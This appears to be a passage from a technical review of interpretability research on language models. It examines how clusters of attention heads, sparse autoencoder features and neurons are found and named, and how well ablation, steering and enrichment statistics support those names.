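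Earlier results give some reason to be cautious about the edges. Merullo and colleagues computed the same score for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to interact, and these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. The results became much clearer when they split each head's matrix into its 64 directions, because two heads may communicate through only one or two of them.

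Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by several measures and checked whether the top pairs contained the 36 heads with known roles in the name task. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. An uninformative ranking would score about 0.25, since 36 of the 144 heads have known roles. The measure Wang uses averaged 0.265. The projection kernel, which measures how much two heads' directions overlap and ignores how strongly each head uses them, averaged 0.395. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not adjust for the distance between layers as Wang does, which may matter because they noticed that high scores often went to heads many layers apart.

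### Stability across seeds

Louvain's result depends on the order in which it visits the nodes, and a random seed sets that order. Wang ran it with ten seeds and compared the partitions using the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index looks at every pair of nodes and gives the share on which two partitions agree, either by grouping the pair in both or by separating it in both. Unrelated partitions agree on many pairs by luck, so the adjusted index corrects for this:

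ARI = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The adjusted index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for unrelated ones. In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by an edge, suppose one partition makes each triangle a group and another moves a bridging node into the other triangle's group. The two partitions agree on 10 of 15 pairs of nodes, or 0.667. Random groups of the same sizes would agree on 0.507 of the pairs on average, so the adjusted index is only 0.32.

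Wang's first partition had an average index of 0.84 with the other nine, and the lowest index was 0.67. Many heads therefore changed community from seed to seed, but the five induction heads and the same two name movers stayed together every time.

Wang's ten seeds test only the clustering step, because the graph and the resolution setting stay the same. Retraining the model would be a harder test. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times and found that each copy used different heads for the same retrieval task. A similar community might still form around those heads, but changing the clustering seed doesn't test this.

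### Removing the induction community

Wang tests the label with the repeated random blocks. GPT-2 small's average loss (minus the log probability of the correct token) is 12.61 in the first block, where the tokens are unpredictable, and 0.21 in the copy. The difference, 12.40, is the induction gain. Wang then mean-ablates all 30 heads, using means taken over both prompts and positions. The loss in the copy rises to 11.76 while the first-block loss barely changes, which removes 94.7 percent of the gain. Ablating five random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the original 30, removes a median of 1.9 percent and at most 4.9 percent.

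Removing the five induction heads alone destroys 60.8 percent, so they don't explain the whole effect. Removing the other 25 members and keeping the induction heads destroys more, 72.9 percent.

Those 25 heads include the previous-token head. When Wang removes it alone, the damage is only 1.9 percent. Removing the other 24 does 13.5 percent damage, which is unremarkable because removing one of the matched random sets did 36.1 percent. Only removing all 25 together does serious damage, probably because some of the 24 provide the same information as the previous-token head.

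The label "induction" is therefore fair for the 25 heads as a group, but we can infer little from it about any one of them, because a few backup heads and twenty irrelevant ones would produce the same figures. Some of the 25 may be ordinary induction heads that ranked sixth or lower. Yamagiwa and colleagues considered the top ten heads when they added induction labels in the same model.

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The table shows the percentage of the induction gain that each ablation removed. The random sets in the last two columns match the whole community, either in heads per layer or only in total size.

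| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
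| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

(The GPT-2 small controls are a fresh draw, which is why they differ slightly from those above.)

GPT-2 medium is the cleanest replication. The model can lose its five top induction heads with little damage, but not the community that contains them. GPT-Neo provides no support, because removing random sets of heads did nearly as much damage as removing the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads (43 percent), and community members make up half of the "same layers" control, so neither column gives a fair comparison. A label that covers so many heads is also not very informative.

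Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggests, by contrast, that induction needs only a few heads. In Pythia 1B, three heads accounted for 94 percent of the effect of ablating its induction heads. However, Xu's inputs repeat only one pair of tokens, and the intact model predicts the right token just 4 percent of the time. A few heads may be enough for such weak copying, whereas GPT-2 small copies Wang's long blocks almost perfectly.

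Wang ablated only the induction community, because its function was known in advance. It is unclear whether removing one of the other four would also stop the copying, or whether removing the induction community would also stop the model from choosing the right name. The latter seems likely because the community includes two name movers. Ablating it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads alone. Testing other communities and other tasks is worthwhile because Li and Subramani's head sets mattered almost as much to other tasks as to their own.

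The community also leaves out neurons that contribute to the gain. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly they couple into the five induction heads. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5 percent of the gain, compared with 0.1 percent for matched random neurons.

### Communities of heads that focus together

Xu clusters heads by how sharply they focus their attention on real inputs. For each head and input, Xu takes the largest attention weight that the head gives to any position, then links heads whose largest weights tend to be higher than usual on the same inputs. Xu then groups the heads with spectral clustering. Xu studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of 64 alternative MLPs in each layer.

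Xu sorts attention heads into six known classes, including induction, previous-token and self (attending to the current token). A head is assigned to a class if its attention to the relevant position is at least 30 times what uniform attention would give, or about 12 percent of its attention with 256 tokens. Xu chooses the number of clusters that best matches these classes, then selects a community to test partly by how consistently its classified heads fall into the same class. The match is still weak, with an adjusted Rand index between clusters and classes of 0.18 to 0.35 in the two dense models (those without experts).

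Xu then zero-ablates the selected community and five random sets of the same size. The table shows the change in loss and how many standard deviations separate the community from the random sets. A positive change means that ablation made the model's performance worse. The synthetic inputs are the repeated token pairs described above.

| Model and inputs | Heads | Community | Random average | z |
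|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.64 |

Xu counts the four dense results as passes, one of them weak. Each of the four communities did more damage than all five random sets, but any one community would do so by chance one time in six. Xu points out that the z of 36.4 is mostly due to the random sets having nearly identical effects. The drop in OLMo's accuracy in that test, from 27.8 to 10.4 percent, is better evidence.

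The natural-text result for Pythia is harder to interpret. Ablation lowered the correct token's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities, by 3.00, which is 52 standard deviations beyond the random sets. Xu suggests that later layers repaired most of the damage, because the loss hardly changed. But the loss depends only on the correct token's probability, so the logits of competing tokens must have fallen by a similar amount, and a drop shared by all tokens doesn't change the prediction. The fall in accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 percent is more convincing evidence that the community matters. However, only one of its nine heads clearly belongs to a known class, which isn't enough to label the community.

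In OLMoE, a promising community of heads was active together but did nothing useful that an ablation test could detect. On natural text, the model's clusters at first had no relation to the known classes (an index of 0.006). Xu then divided the inputs into four groups according to which experts the model used, and in one group the index rose to 0.191. None of ten random divisions produced an index that high. Yet ablating the best community from that group improved the model's predictions, and did so more on the other inputs than on the group where Xu had found it. Zero ablation may partly explain this improvement, since removing random heads also lowered the loss in all three natural-text tests.

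Xu also ran the ablation test on partly trained models. Early in Pythia 1B's training, its previous-token heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no harm. In OLMo 1B, after 2 billion tokens of training, the heads that would later attend to the first token barely did so, yet removing them already lowered accuracy far more than removing random heads did. Both Xu and Wang identify their known heads by where they attend, but a head can have the right attention pattern before removing it does any harm.

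## Clusters named by the skills, topics or concepts they are associated with

Wang could call a community of attention heads "induction" because researchers already knew what some of its members did. For most clusters, nobody knows what any member does, so the name has to come from outside the network. A common method is to take an existing list of categories, such as school subjects, document types or countries, and name the cluster after the category most strongly associated with it. This method needs few resources and is easy to automate, but even a random cluster will be associated with some category more strongly than the others.

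### Over-representation

A category is over-represented in a cluster if it is more common there than in the network as a whole. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 10,000 features, and 1,000 of them, or 10 percent, are active on code. A clustering algorithm returns a cluster of 50 features, and 20 of them are active on code. A random set of 50 would include five such features on average, so code is four times as common in the cluster as expected. The probability of drawing 20 or more by chance is

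P = Σ C(1000, x) × C(9000, 50 − x) / C(10000, 50),

where x runs from 20 to 50 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each term counts the ways to draw x code features and 50 − x others. The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. This calculation is the one-sided version of Fisher's exact test.

That figure holds only if nobody tried any category besides code. Suppose the list has 100 categories, each covering 10 percent of the features. The probability that a random cluster of 50 features contains ten or more from any given category is about 0.024, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the categories are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 reaches ten is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 91 percent. The top category in a random cluster would typically have about 11 members, more than twice the expected five, so it would look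 like a reasonable label.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 100 categories, the p-value for code rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still convincing, but a category with ten members no longer counts as evidence. If there are also 200 clusters to name, there are 20,000 tests, and code still passes with a p-value of 0.0004. Many studies use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, as Hod and colleagues did for their lesion tests.

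Biologists have long used this method to name groups of genes. *Sparse Contextual Coupling Reshapes Diffusion Geometry in Multilayer Hypergraphs* (2026), a study of gene networks, follows the standard procedure. It finds communities with the Leiden algorithm, tests each community against each known category with Fisher's exact test, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The overlap must also exceed a minimum share of the category's genes, so that a tiny overlap doesn't produce a label. The study forms the communities without using the categories; otherwise, finding a category over-represented in a community would not be evidence of a link between them.

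The recipe requires a suitable background set, and a poor choice can produce an unwarranted label. If all 50 features in the cluster come from a layer where 30 percent of features are active on code, the expected number active on code is 15. The probability of finding 20 or more is then about 8 percent, so a cluster with 20 is not significantly more associated with code than its layer.

Fisher's test also treats the 50 features as independent draws, although the algorithm grouped them because they resemble each other. In an extreme case, the cluster might be ten sets of five near-identical features. The 20 code features would then amount to four independent ones out of ten. The probability of getting at least four by chance is about 1.3 percent, which would not be significant after correcting for 100 categories. Clusters built from co-activation are especially prone to this problem, because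 features that are active on the same texts will share those texts' categories.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, tested features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes that most activated each feature with five databases of gene functions and interactions. After correction, 52.4 percent of the 82,525 features matched at least one entry.

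Kendiukhov then drew a co-activation graph for each layer. The edges use pointwise mutual information, log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))], where P(i, j) is the share of positions at which features i and j are both active. The value is 0 when two features coincide as often as expected by chance and 1 when they coincide twice as often. The Leiden algorithm found 141 modules in total, 6 to 12 per layer. Kendiukhov gave them names such as "Immune Signaling" and "Translation" (the making of proteins).

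These modules are named only by association, but Kendiukhov also tested 50 individual features by ablation. Zeroing a feature disturbed the model's output at the genes in its annotation more than at other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. The averages give a ratio of 23, so a few features must be far more specific than the rest. The other test used data from laboratory experiments that suppressed transcription factors, genes that control other genes. If the model had learned which genes each factor controls, its features should have responded in a way specific to those genes, but they did so for only 3 of 48 factors. So the annotations correctly describe which genes belong together, but they give little evidence that the model represents how one gene controls another.

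### Cognitive skills

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used 53 mental skills from psychology, including working memory, planning and empathy, to study three related language models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Drawing on earlier research, they sorted the skills into four broad functions: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition.

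The nodes of their component graph are whole weight matrices, such as the matrix that computes the queries in one attention layer. Nobody can observe directly which skill a matrix serves, so the researchers linked the two through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 read up to 100 questions from each set and listed the skills that each question requires. Separately, the researchers pruned the model once for each dataset, deleting the weights that a gradient-based estimate rated least important for those questions. They define the importance of a matrix to a dataset as

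importance = (1 − |change in accuracy|) × share of the matrix's weights that survive.

If pruning changes accuracy by 0.1 and leaves 80 percent of a matrix in place, the importance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 30 of the dataset's questions require reasoning, the dataset adds 30 × 0.72 = 21.6 to the link between "reasoning" and that matrix. Adding the contributions of all 174 datasets gives each matrix a profile of 53 numbers, one for each skill. To compute the edge between two matrices, the researchers multiply the two profiles skill by skill and sum the products. They build a second graph the same way, with skills as nodes. Two skills have a strong edge if they are linked to the same matrices.

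These links are very indirect. If most of a dataset's questions require both reasoning and reading, every matrix that matters for the dataset is linked to both skills. A matrix that keeps most of its weights regardless of the dataset will be linked to every skill, and strongly to the skills that GPT-3.5 lists most often.

Bhandari and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times on the graph of matrices and merged the results, because single runs differ. They also ran Louvain on the graph of skills and compared its communities with the four human functions. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models and every level of pruning, so the skill communities matched the human functions no better than random groups would. There is no obvious reason to expect skills in a network to be grouped by the categories psychologists use for the mind.

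The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills. Chi-squared tests, which compare observed counts with the counts expected if every community had the same mix, gave p-values below 0.05 throughout. But when the counts are large, even very small differences can be significant. If "reasoning" makes up 11 percent of one community's skill counts and 10 percent of another's, the difference is not significant with 100 counts in each community but is significant (p = 0.02) with 10,000. These skill counts come from as many as 17,400 questions, so a significant result does not mean that any community specialises enough to be named after a skill.

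The researchers then tested each community by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on datasets with a similar mix of skills. In one condition, they trained only the matrices in the community. In another, they trained a random set of the same size, replacing each matrix with one of the same type from a layer or two away. They also trained the matrices of all the communities together, and measured the model without fine-tuning for comparison.

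Training the community changed its weights more than the other kinds of training did, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy over training the random set. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are spread widely across these models.

The result does not support naming the communities after skills, but fine-tuning is a weak test of specialisation because a model may be able to learn a task in many places, including ones it doesn't currently use for that task. Matrices of the same type in neighbouring layers may also have similar functions, in which case the random sets were too similar to the communities to reveal a difference. A more direct test would be to ablate a community and check whether accuracy falls mainly on the datasets that require the skills associated with it.

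### Document types and topics

Clusters are easier to name by document type than by skill, because large text collections already record where each document came from. Li, Michaud and colleagues used such records to name clusters of sparse autoencoder features in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024). They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, one such collection, through the language model Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. Their graph joins features that tend to be active in the same blocks, even if they are never active on the same token. For example, one feature might respond to opening brackets and another to variable names, but both would end up in a code cluster.

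The researchers tried five measures of co-occurrence and obtained the clearest results with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

where a is the number of blocks in which both features are active, b and c are the numbers in which only one is, and d is the number in which neither is. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they share 50 blocks, φ = (50 × 850 − 50 × 50) / 90,000, or 0.44. If they share ten blocks, as chance predicts, φ is exactly 0. The simple matching coefficient, another of the five measures, is the share of blocks on which the two features agree. In the chance case it is 0.82, because both features are silent most of the time.

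Li and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide the features into two or three groups, which they call lobes by analogy with the brain. To name the lobes, they ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block of text. With three lobes, one usually had the largest share active on code and mathematics, another on short messages and dialogue, and the third on scientific papers. All five measures of co-occurrence produced a code and mathematics lobe, so that lobe is unlikely to be an artifact of the measure chosen.

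The very strong statistical results in *The Geometry of Concepts* concern whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions in the model's activation space, not whether the lobes' names are right. In one test, the researchers clustered the features again by direction and measured how well these clusters matched the lobes. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average they got after randomly shuffling the direction-based cluster labels. In the other test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, and it beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

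Both tests show that co-occurrence and direction are related. The numbers are large partly because the shuffled results barely vary, as with Xu's z of 36.4. But neither test uses the document types, so swapping the names "code and mathematics" and "dialogue" would not change either result.

The evidence for the names is a count of the leading lobes for each document type, which shows only association. Li and colleagues did not test whether removing a lobe made the model worse at predicting code while it still predicted dialogue well. They use "functional" to mean that the features in a lobe tend to be active together. With only three groups for about 16,000 features, the names could also be right on average but wrong for many individual features.

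In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) cluster neurons instead of features and form much finer groups. They gave Qwen2.5 models thousands of texts in seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and ethics. Their algorithm divides the neurons and texts into matched groups at the same time, so that each group of neurons is highly active on its own texts. It alternates between reassigning neurons and reassigning texts, and penalises very small groups.

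Yu and colleagues name a module by giving a language model the texts that activate it most and asking what those texts have in common. The resulting names include "Algorithmic Programming" and "Creative Writing". When they asked for 20 modules instead of 10, the programming module split into narrower ones, such as "Code Analysis & Debugging".

Yu and colleagues tested the modules by averaging each module's activation on a text and training a simple classifier to predict the text's category from these averages. With 15 modules from the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 82.4 percent of new texts, compared with 79.1 percent for modules found by k-means and about 14 percent for random guessing. The modules therefore carry information about a text's category. But the classifier never uses the modules' names, so the test evaluates only the grouping, and shuffling the names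 would not change the result. The small lead over k-means also suggests that many reasonable groupings would do nearly as well. The researchers did not ablate any modules, so their labels also rest only on association.

### Countries and relations

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used interventions both to choose their modules and to test them. Their prompts combine a concept with a relation. In "The capital city of China is", the concept is China and the relation is "capital city". The prompts covered three facts about ten countries, the translation of eleven English words into three languages, and five operations on eight verbs, such as finding the past tense.

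One method builds a new graph of sparse autoencoder features for each prompt, using Gemma 2 2B. In each layer, it keeps the features that are among the five most active on at least one token. It joins two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. It then deletes features active on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large body of text, because such features are too general to interpret. Each connected piece that remains is a module, so the method needs no community detection algorithm or resolution setting.

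A correlation of 0.9 is easier to reach than it sounds, because a single prompt contains only a few dozen tokens. Two features that are active only at the word "China" in a prompt have a correlation of 1, whatever each detects. A module could therefore be little more than a list of the uncommon features that respond to one word.

Deng and colleagues first tried to name the modules from published descriptions of their features, which a language model had written from the texts that activate each feature. Many descriptions fitted, but others were badly misleading. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some modules for translation languages were described as being about programming.

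The researchers therefore ablated the modules to see how the model's answers changed. For most prompts, two or three modules had a much larger effect than the others. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent as the capital of China. When the researchers ablated one module, the leading answers became Madrid (39 percent), Warsaw (10 percent) and Rome (9.5 percent). These are still capital cities, but of the wrong countries, so "China" is a sensible name for this module. When they ablated another module, the leading answers included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", which suggests that the model was still using the country but not the "capital of" relation.

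This approach worked for countries, but in the other two tasks no single module gave such a clean result, so the researchers combined several modules by hand to represent each word or relation. Because they used ablation to select the modules, the ablation results can't be an independent test of the names.

Steering is a better test. The researchers asked the questions in a new format, ablated the module for the concept in the question, and amplified the module for a different concept. For example, they asked for the main language of China while ablating the "China" module and amplifying the "Nigeria" module. The model gave "English" a probability of 71 percent, followed by Yoruba and other Nigerian languages. They steered relations in the same way, and then concepts and relations together. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the answer predicted from the amplified modules'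 names.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Word translation | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb operations | 48 | 23 | 19 |

The country results are strong evidence for the labels, even without a matched random control, because amplifying random features would hardly ever turn an answer about China into the right answer about Nigeria. The figures were similar for the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93, 97 and 92 percent.

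The success rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the amplification strength that worked best on these same questions. For countries, the best strength was 0.10 times each feature's highest recorded activation. Success fell to 87 percent at 0.05 and to 54 percent at 0.20. Based on the paper's answer key, 12 of the 270 attempts to change the country could also succeed without any steering, because the original and target countries have the same answer. France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and the key gives English as the main language of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States.

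The researchers also repeated the country experiment using only the feature with the largest effect from each module. This succeeded in 83 percent of attempts for countries, 83 percent for relations and 75 percent for both. The full modules did better by 10 to 15 percentage points, but one feature from each module produced most of the effect.

To test whether the modules affect only what their labels describe, Deng and colleagues ablated the modules for one task and measured accuracy on the others, where the intact model answers every question correctly. Ablating the country modules left accuracy at 100 percent on verbs and on questions about other countries and facts, but reduced it to 93 percent on translation. Ablating the translation modules reduced accuracy on other translations to 83 percent but did not reduce it on the other tasks. The verb modules were much less specific. Ablating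 them reduced accuracy to 73 percent on country facts and 64 percent on translation, so a label such as "past tense" describes only part of what these modules do.

Some of the verb failures suggest better labels. When the researchers amplified the module for "sink" and asked for a past tense, the model sometimes output "sought" or "slid", as if the module stood for words that begin with *s*. Amplifying the module for capitalisation often produced strings of capitalised words instead of capitalising the word in the question, so the module seems to represent a style of text rather than the operation its label names. For synonyms, antonyms and the past tense, changing the relation never worked. The researchers suggest that attention heads may handle such relations, since so many words can be the right answer that a module can't simply promote them all.

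Even in the country task, steering is better evidence for labels that say what a module represents than for labels that say how it works. The experimenter directly sets the activation of every feature in the module, in every layer, so steering could work even if the features had no effect on each other. Eight of the ten country modules begin in the first layer, while the relation modules lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. This is consistent with the model first identifying the country and later picking out the relevant fact, but steering whole modules doesn't test whether that happens.

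When the researchers used transcoders on the translation task, they managed to change the target language in only about 27 percent of attempts, compared with 98 percent with sparse autoencoders. In some prompts they could ablate nearly all the most active transcoder features without changing the answer. They attribute this partly to information in the error term, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

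## Feature groups labelled by people and by language models

Deng and colleagues chose their countries and relations first and then looked for the features behind them. With an attribution graph, researchers choose only a prediction, such as "Austin" after "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They trace it back through the features that contributed to it, then sort those features into groups called supernodes and name each group. At first people did the sorting by hand. In 2026, researchers had a language model do it for a few cents per graph, and its groups did about as well as people's on one automated test and better on another. However, groups whose names didn't capture how the model being studied gets its answer also scored high on these tests.

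### From a prediction to a graph

The nodes of the graph are transcoder features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The approximate output of the MLP in layer l is

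ŷₗ = Σ Wₖₗ aₖ,

where the sum runs over every layer k up to and including l, aₖ lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and Wₖₗ holds the vectors that those features add at layer l. This shortens the graph. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one of their graphs contained a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

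The approximation is imperfect, so Ameisen and colleagues make two adjustments for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they hold the attention patterns at their original values. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Both adjustments have a cost. Nobody can label an error node, and a graph with fixed attention can't explain why a head attended where it did. For a sentence that an induction head completes with "Sally", the graph reveals only that "Sally" appeared earlier. (The website Neuronpedia now also offers graphs with nodes for attention, including one for the Dallas prompt.)

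With attention fixed, a feature's input is simply the sum of its incoming edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each one influences the output along every path. They take absolute edge weights, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and put the results in a table A. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A covers paths of one step, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose that a "say Austin" feature supplies half of the output's incoming weight, and a Texas feature supplies 0.6 of the "say Austin" feature's. The two-step path gives the Texas feature an influence of 0.3, and a direct edge worth 0.1 would raise it to 0.4. Keeping the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

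### Sorting the features by hand

A person labels a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers usually respond to particular words, while those in late layers usually promote particular words and so get labels such as "say Austin". Features in middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them may also require looking at which other features they connect to.

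Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, and "capital" features excite "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promote "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group. Direct edges also connect "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

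Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, to find a similar Texas group in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The group has six features in layers 4 to 20, all active at the word "Dallas". Arora and colleagues replicated the capitals case study with ordinary MLP neurons, so the result doesn't depend on transcoders.

Features in the same group can have different general meanings. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to law and government in Texas. That has little to do with Dallas, but only the "Texas" part of the feature's meaning matters on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also include features that respond to several unrelated things, if one of those things is relevant to the prompt. For example, their Michael Jordan group has a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

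Grouping also compensates for features that are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a "say during" group would have different members on different prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, therefore describe these graphs as traces of a single run, not general algorithms. The Dallas graph is evidence about how the model answers one question, and a Texas group from another prompt could contain different features.

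Top-activating texts can also mislead the reader. Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is typically active just before "Austin" but makes "Austin" less likely. Someone who read only the texts would probably mislabel it "say Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their output vectors or by the graph's edges, but no automated method gave all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their manual groups were and left readers to judge. The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say it usually takes one to two hours to get the overall picture of a graph, and follow-up experiments take more time. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the one that produced the Dallas graph.

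### Inhibiting Dallas, Texas and the rest

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running any interventions, so they couldn't rename a group to fit the result. They then inhibited one group at a time in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.

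The answers changed as expected from the labels. With "Dallas" inhibited, the model gave the capitals of other states, and with "say a capital" inhibited, it gave words that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". These results support the labels much better than a fall in the probability of "Austin" would, since inhibiting almost any influential group could cause that.

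Some of the other results are less informative than they look. The experiments hold attention fixed, so the direct effect of a Dallas feature on a Texas feature is a product of fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an intervention is almost certain to confirm such an edge. The effects further along the chain, on "say Austin" and on the answer itself, could have been different.

To inhibit a group, the researchers set its activations to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. In another of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, one group had only a minor effect at −1 times its original activation and a clear one at −5 times. These experiments show that a group can influence the answer, but not that it is necessary in the sense an ablation would test. The team also typically tried intervening at several layers and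 used the one with the largest effect, which makes the effects look bigger than they would at an arbitrary layer.

Cross-layer transcoders may introduce their own error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a toy logic model with known workings, in which such transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. This kind of error would hide a Texas step rather than add a false one, so it casts more doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin than on the Texas group.

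### Giving the job to a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the labelling and grouping with GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI. They made graphs for Gemma 2 2B with a separate transcoder for each layer. For every feature in the pruned graph, they gave GPT-5 mini five texts that activate the feature and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and GPT-5 mini wrote a label with a short explanation. The labels for the Dallas prompt include "Texas (state)", "Dallas (city)", "say capital city" and "capital (economics)". The last is for a feature that responds to the word "capital" in texts about finance.

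GPT-5 mini then sorted the descriptions in three passes:

1. It read the 50 most influential features, proposed named groups and placed features in them, leaving out any that seemed irrelevant.
2. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50 and either added each to an existing group, left it out or, rarely, started a new group.
3. It reviewed the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

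The instructions limit names to five words and favour specific ones, such as "California" rather than "a place". Features that represent a word, features that promote it and features that suppress it must be grouped separately. Features for grammar and punctuation normally stay ungrouped. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents if it has about 585.

This pipeline groups features only by their descriptions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the model is not given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. Other researchers have clustered neurons by what drives them and what they promote. The drawn graph has arrows between its groups, but those arrows were not used to form or name the groups.

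### Two detection scores

Patel and colleagues compared their feature groups with groups people had made for 15 graphs released with circuit-tracer. The prompts include simple facts, analogies, grammar and two small sums. Several are variants of each other, such as a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport in English, French and Spanish.

To score a group, they first had a language model condense its members' descriptions into one. For feature detection, a judge model gets this group description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one that belongs to the group. For text detection, it gets the group description and ten texts, and has to pick the five that activate the group's features. Guessing would score 10 percent on the first test and 50 percent on the second. The table gives averages over the 15 graphs. "Top 50" means the pipeline sorted only the 50 most influential features.

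| Who made the groups | Feature detection (%) | Text detection (%) | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6 | 81.8 | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4 | 83.2 | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random grouping | 22.1 | 54.7 | – | – |

The top-50 setting makes the fairest comparison because its groups are closest in number and size to the human ones. The pipeline's groups score 14 points higher than the human groups on feature detection. The two are level on text detection, where the judge picks correctly about four times in five. Random groups do far worse on both tests.

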